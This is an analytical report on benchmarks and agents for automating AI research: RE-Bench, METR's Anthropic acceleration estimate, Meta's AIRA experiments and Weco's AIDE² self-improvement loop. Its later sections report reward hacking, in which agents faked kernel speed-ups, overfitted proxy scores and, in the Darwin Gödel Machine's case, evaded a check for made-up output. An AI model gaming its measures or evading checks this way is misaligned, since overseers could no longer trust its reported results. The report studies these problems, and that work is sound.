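In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 on quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

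The group's next model relied on time horizons, so RE-Bench affected it only as part of that measure. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group considered the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available" for extrapolating to very capable AI. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. Forecasters also disagreed about whether the trend would keep steepening, an assumption that greatly changed the predicted dates.

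By August 2026 Lifland and his co-authors preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assumed that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, one doubling takes the uplift to 2 and another takes it to 3.

### Later models and scaffolds

RE-Bench itself has become too easy to separate the best models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists pass rates from METR's time-horizon data:

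| Model | RE-Bench runs passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These figures aren't comparable with the averages from 2024, because a run that falls just short of the pass mark counts as a complete failure. DeepSeek-V3 has a pass rate of 0%, although METR found that it did as well as an expert at the 24th percentile when it had eight hours for several runs. Still, the rise to 97% is far too large for the scoring to explain.

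Specialised scaffolds made little difference to the newer models' time horizons. In February 2026 METR compared its general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

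METR didn't include AIDE in this comparison, so the result doesn't directly apply to AIDE. On MLE-bench, scaffolds still made a substantial difference in 2025.

High scores on RE-Bench didn't convince METR that AI could take over research. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It found the company's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, citing its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It objected, among other things, to Anthropic's staff survey, which had a small sample and coarse answer options. METR had also found in earlier research that it was hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

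### The evidence forecasters use now

By November 2026, METR was measuring the pace of research inside Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work. METR examined internal performance data, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

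The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence still concerns tasks with clear answers, so the objection to RE-Bench applies here too. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. They can't repeat the assessment either, although anyone can rerun AIDE.

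If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Overall progress comes from growth in training compute, c, and from better software, s. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to speed up by a factor r such that

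c + r·s = 2(c + s), so r = 2 + c/s

When the two contribute equally, r is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of r², which is 4 to 9. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12, but METR's criticism of staff surveys is a reason not to treat that figure as strong confirmation.

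The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply in response. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call METR's assessment their biggest source of evidence. They infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which fits METR's estimates, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November 2026.

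They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their methods give somewhat different dates:

| Evidence extrapolated | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
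| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

None of these methods starts from a RE-Bench score or uses AIDE. They aren't independent, though, because most rely on data from Anthropic, and an error in METR's estimate would affect several at once. Public tests have also become less informative about the strongest models. In METR's update on public models that same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

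## Which parts of AIDE mattered: Meta's experiments and Weco's automated redesign

OpenAI and METR tested AIDE as a whole, so their results can't separate the effect of its search policy from that of its operators. Toledo and colleagues at Meta changed one part of AIDE at a time, in a study presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. In July 2026 Weco announced AIDE², a system in which one AI agent rewrites another's code.

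### Two alternatives to greedy search

Toledo and colleagues at Meta describe an agent like AIDE as a search algorithm with interchangeable parts: a search policy, a set of operators and a scoring function. They count AIDE's summary of past attempts as a fourth operator, called memory. They could then keep AIDE's operators and replace only its greedy search policy.

One replacement was Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It sometimes returns to a weaker branch of the tree in case that branch leads somewhere better. For each script v that came from a script u, it calculates

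UCT(v) = Q(v) + c · √( log N(u) / (N(v) + ε) )

N(v) is the number of evaluations so far in v's branch, and Q(v) is their average validation score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second term gives less-explored branches a bonus, which shrinks as N(v) grows. The constant c sets the size of the bonus, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The search starts at the root and keeps moving to the child with the highest value until it reaches a script with no children. From there it produces several new scripts (five in Meta's runs), tries to repair any that crash, and scores them. Finally, it updates N and Q for every script on the path back to the root.

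Suppose ten evaluations have passed through the root, eight of them in a strong branch that averages 0.8 and two in a weak branch that averages 0.5. The choice of c then decides where the search goes next:

| c | Strong branch | Weak branch | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Strong |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.77 | Strong |
| 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Weak |

Evolutionary search, the other replacement, keeps a population of scripts and picks parents with probability proportional to their scores. Scripts scoring 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 would have a 40%, 30% and 30% chance of being picked. The agent then either improves one parent or applies crossover, a new operator that combines parts of two scripts. The offspring replace the lowest-scoring scripts. In principle, crossover could find combinations of changes that AIDE's one-change rule misses.

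### What changed the medal rate

Meta ran its main experiments on MLE-bench Lite with DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model that it could host on its own servers. Each agent made 20 attempts at each competition, under the usual 24-hour limit.

With AIDE's operators, the search policy hardly mattered. Monte Carlo tree search had similar medal rates at all three values of c in the table above, and evolutionary search brought no gain either. Removing the memory operator also left AIDE's medal rate almost unchanged.

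Toledo and colleagues concluded that the operators were the bottleneck, and wrote a new set with these changes:

- The prompts ask for minimal ideas at first, and for more advanced ones as the number of scripts made from the same parent grows. AIDE always asks for simple drafts.
- When drafting or improving, the model sees only earlier attempts that started from the same script, which should discourage it from repeating one idea across the whole tree. When debugging, it sees all previous repairs in that chain, so that it doesn't undo a fix and then redo it.
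- The prompts tell reasoning models to think at length before answering. The new operators produced about twice as much text as AIDE's.

Meta calls the agents that use these operators AIRA, for AI Research Agents, and the environment that runs them AIRA-dojo.

| Test environment | Model | Operators | Search policy | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | o1-preview | AIDE | Greedy | 35.2% |
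| AIRA-dojo | o1-preview | AIDE | Greedy | 45.9% |
| AIRA-dojo | DeepSeek R1 | AIDE | Greedy | 39.8% |
| AIRA-dojo | DeepSeek R1 | AIRA | Greedy | 45.5% |
| AIRA-dojo | DeepSeek R1 | AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 47% |

The new operators added 5.7 percentage points under the same greedy policy. Switching to tree search added another 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. With OpenAI's o3, the greedy policy and tree search again won medals at about the same rate, though tree search won slightly more golds.

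It's unclear which of the changes to the operators helped, because Meta introduced them together. The agent had already done just as well without AIDE's memory, so narrowing the memory may not have contributed much. The extra reasoning is at least as plausible an explanation. If it helped, part of the gain came from having the model do more work at each step, which is less interesting than finding a better way to organise research.

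Later work mostly agrees that elaborate search adds little by itself. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper introducing another research agent, cites Meta's experiments as evidence that operators are a key bottleneck. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks and found that a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent, with both well ahead of the rest. Greedy search tended to do better where improvements were plentiful, and broader search where they were rare. An agent that switched to broader exploration when its progress stalled outperformed all six.

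*FML-bench* also found no significant link between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final score, while early convergence was associated with performance. So AIDE's tendency to settle on one approach may hurt its scores less than its critics suppose, at least on tasks with many small improvements to find.

### The test environment made the largest difference

AIDE gained more from moving to Meta's environment than from Meta's new operators. With o1-preview and the same scaffold design, its medal rate rose from 35.2% to 45.9% after the move, about the same as Meta's redesigned agents achieved with R1. Chan and colleagues reported the earlier rate for these competitions as 34.3%, which would make the gain slightly larger.

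Meta credits AIRA-dojo, but the hardware also changed. Each of Meta's agents had an Nvidia H200, a far more powerful graphics processor than the A10 OpenAI used. With a faster processor, a script can train a larger model in the same time, or AIDE can try more scripts in the 24 hours. Meta also wrote its own implementation of AIDE and cut the time limit for running one script from nine hours to four. In early trials, the shorter limit produced more working scripts but left the medal rate unchanged.

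OpenAI had found no clear benefit from adding graphics processors, which counts somewhat against the hardware explanation. But that test used GPT-4o, and o1-preview may have made better use of the H200. Nobody has published a run of Meta's version of AIDE on an A10, so we can't tell how many of the 10.7 points came from the hardware rather than the software.

The environment mattered again in the final version of the study, from November 2025. When Toledo and colleagues reran their best agents with improved infrastructure and more reasoning effort from the model, the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite reached 55%. On the full benchmark, one agent won a medal in every attempt at two of the 15 most complex competitions, but never won one in nine others.

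A comparison between two scaffolds from different laboratories is therefore weak evidence unless the hardware and infrastructure match and each scaffold is run enough times. Toledo and colleagues showed that agents' rankings could change when they sampled only a few runs. They recommend at least 10 runs per competition and preferably 20, far more than OpenAI ran for OpenHands.

### The gap between validation and test scores

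Over 24 hours in Meta's tests, AIDE's validation scores kept rising while its performance on the hidden test levelled off and even fell slightly.

Some of this comes from picking the best of many noisy measurements. Suppose an agent writes scripts that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each validation score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the highest of 10 scores will be about 81.5%, and the highest of 100 about 82.5%. The agent appears to improve as it writes more scripts, even though they are all equally accurate.

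Greedy search can make this worse, because a script that scores well by luck also becomes the starting point for the next one. Monte Carlo tree search averages scores over a whole branch, so a single lucky score has less influence.

To measure how much relying on validation scores lowered the agents' results, Toledo and colleagues gave them access to the true test score, which they would never have in a real competition. In one version, the agent used the test score both to guide its search and to choose its final script. In another, it searched by validation score as usual and used the test score only for the final choice.

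| Agent, with DeepSeek R1 | Gain from using test scores throughout |
|---|---|
| AIDE, greedy | 16.6 points |
| AIRA, greedy | 15 points |
| AIRA, evolutionary | 12.4 points |
| AIRA, Monte Carlo tree search | 9.4 points |

For AIDE, this is almost three times the gain from the new operators. Using the test score only to choose which script to submit closed the whole gap for tree search and evolutionary search, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents. So the agents had often already written a medal-winning script but submitted a different one.

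Better validation could not add the full 16.6 points. An agent that picks scripts by test score also benefits from lucky scores, so some of the extra medals would not reflect better models. Testing the three scripts with the best validation scores is a more realistic remedy and added about 10 points, but it still requires fresh data and someone to make the final choice.

When Meta extended the search to 90 hours, AIDE plateaued, while the greedy AIRA agent peaked at about 53% and then declined as it overfitted. Given more time, an agent that optimises a proxy score can therefore end up exploiting errors in that score without intending to cheat. A company that gives such agents more computing power also has to improve its measurements or hold back some data from the search.

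### AIDE²: an agent that rewrites a research agent

Weco designed AIDE² around that separation between the score an agent sees and the score that counts. As Srikanth and colleagues describe it, the system has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves the code for a task, guided by a public score, until it has spent a fixed number of dollars on model fees and running programs. It then submits one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the grades of earlier versions of the research agent and rewrites the best one's code. The grade of a version a is

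g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

where T is the number of tasks and each r is the score of the agent's submitted solution on private data it never saw. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far, so the outer loop is itself a greedy search.

The tasks involved training machine learning models, writing algorithms for programming contests, and improving the scaffolds of other AI agents. The research agent started as a pared-down version of AIDE and ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model. The outer agent ran on the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. Its scaffold was Weco's production version of AIDE, which the company's engineers had developed over two years. This production version also served as the human-tuned baseline.

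In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-tuned agent's 0.749. In two more runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

The final grade is the highest of many noisy ones, so it is subject to the same selection effect as AIDE's validation scores. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a lucky grade could lead the loop to accept a bad rewrite and then build on it. Tests that played no part in the selection are better evidence.

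### Tests outside the loop

Weco's July report used three outside benchmarks: MLE-bench Lite, the programming contests of ALE-Bench, and a weather-forecasting task built on WeatherBench 2. The September paper added FML-bench. The final agent, AIDE₈₅ (named after the step that produced it), matched or exceeded the human-tuned agent on all four. The earlier AIDE₄₇ did better than AIDE₈₅ on MLE-bench and the weather task.

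The result on the weather task is the most impressive because none of the selection tasks resembled it. The agents had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ both found the same family of changes in every run, while the starting agent and the human-tuned agent each found a comparable solution in at most one run. Each agent had only three runs on this one task, so the result doesn't show how the agents would do in other sciences.

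AIDE₈₅ differs from its ancestor in search policy and prompts. It labels each draft with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "ensemble", and usually picks the next strategy with a formula related to the one in Monte Carlo tree search. Every five steps, it also tries a different strategy on the best script so far. Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history, which made them 7 times shorter on MLE-bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-bench.

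The shorter prompts may explain why changing the agent's memory helped here but not in Meta's tests. AIDE² limits each run by cost, so an agent with cheaper prompts can afford more steps. Meta limited its agents by time and hosted the model itself, so long prompts restricted them less. Weco didn't test the changes separately, and Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which ones drive the improvement. At least one change, a rule meant to avoid scripts with lucky scores, had no effect on which script the agent submitted.

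### Did the new agents cheat less?

Weco also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving the intended goal. The agents had to speed up kernels and could see how fast each kernel ran in isolation. Weco then put the kernels into programs that train small models and checked how much of the speed-up remained.

By this measure, the starting agent hacked the reward in 55% of cases, AIDE₄₇ and the human-tuned agent in 39%, and AIDE₈₅ in 32%. Nobody had asked the outer agent to reduce cheating. One plausible cause of the drop is that AIDE² selects agents by private scores, so tricks that work only on the public score don't help an agent get selected.

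Weco tested only 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is suggestive, but the three-case difference between AIDE₈₅ and the human-tuned agent could easily be chance. The measure also counts kernels that were legitimate but failed to carry over to a new setting. In July Weco had reported 63% for the starting agent and 34% for AIDE₈₅, according to *AIDE²* (2026), an account of that report by the software consultancy Noqta.

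One task's scoring program also had an exploitable fault: it crashed whenever a single test case failed. The outer agent fixed the fault with a patch.

### How much self-improvement Weco claims

In its July report, Weco claimed that AIDE² had reached Level 1 on a scale of self-improvement, but did not claim Level 2. An online explainer by iCompaas quotes the definition of Level 1 as a system that improves itself "more efficiently than humans improving the same system by hand". At Level 2, which Weco calls "ignition", each new version must also be better than the last at making improvements.

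The Level 1 claim rests on comparing eight days of automated work with two years of human work, which overstates the automation's advantage. The outer agent's scaffold was a product of those two years, and Claude Opus 4.7 came out only in April 2026, so Weco's engineers couldn't have used it for most of that time. The engineers also had to build a product that customers could use, whereas Srikanth and colleagues admit that the evolved agents are complex, hard to interpret and awkward to deploy. Still, the loop found improvements the engineers had missed, and these carried over to other benchmarks.

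To test for ignition, Weco put AIDE₄₇ in the outer loop and compared it with the human-tuned agent in the same role. Each made three runs of 50 steps. AIDE₄₇ neared its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-tuned agent, but their final grades were nearly equal, at 0.780 and 0.782. Weco calls the result inconclusive and says a decisive test would cost too much.

In the main run, the agent that rewrote the research agent stayed the same throughout, which bears on whether "recursive self-improvement" is the right name. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) argues that repeated optimisation isn't enough to establish recursive improvement, and that existing studies don't yet show reliably accelerating progress. The ignition test is the part of Weco's work that addresses this objection, and it found no clear advantage.

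An earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, comes closer to literal self-modification. It starts with one coding agent that produces altered versions of itself, which are archived as starting points for further changes. Clune, Minqi Jiang (a co-author of the Meta study, not Weco's founder) and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed, handmade procedures at the top level, such as AIDE²'s outer loop, limit how fast such systems can improve. Srikanth and colleagues object that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses software engineering skill as a stand-in for the ability to improve an agent, whereas AIDE² measures performance on AI research tasks directly.

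The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, uses AIDE² as an example of a local loop in which people still set the goals, tests and budget. The article says the quality of the tests limits what such systems can achieve. It reports that AIDE² produced false speed-ups and that the Darwin Gödel Machine evaded a check for made-up output, and it recommends hidden tests over instructions not to cheat.

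Zhengyao Jiang and his colleagues at Weco argue that research yields less and less for each additional dollar, and that agents that keep improving their own research methods could counter that trend. But according to Noqta, they wrote in July that "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system". They say that automating scaffold design shifts part of the bottleneck from expert engineers to computing power, and that the price of computing power stopped them from settling the ignition test.
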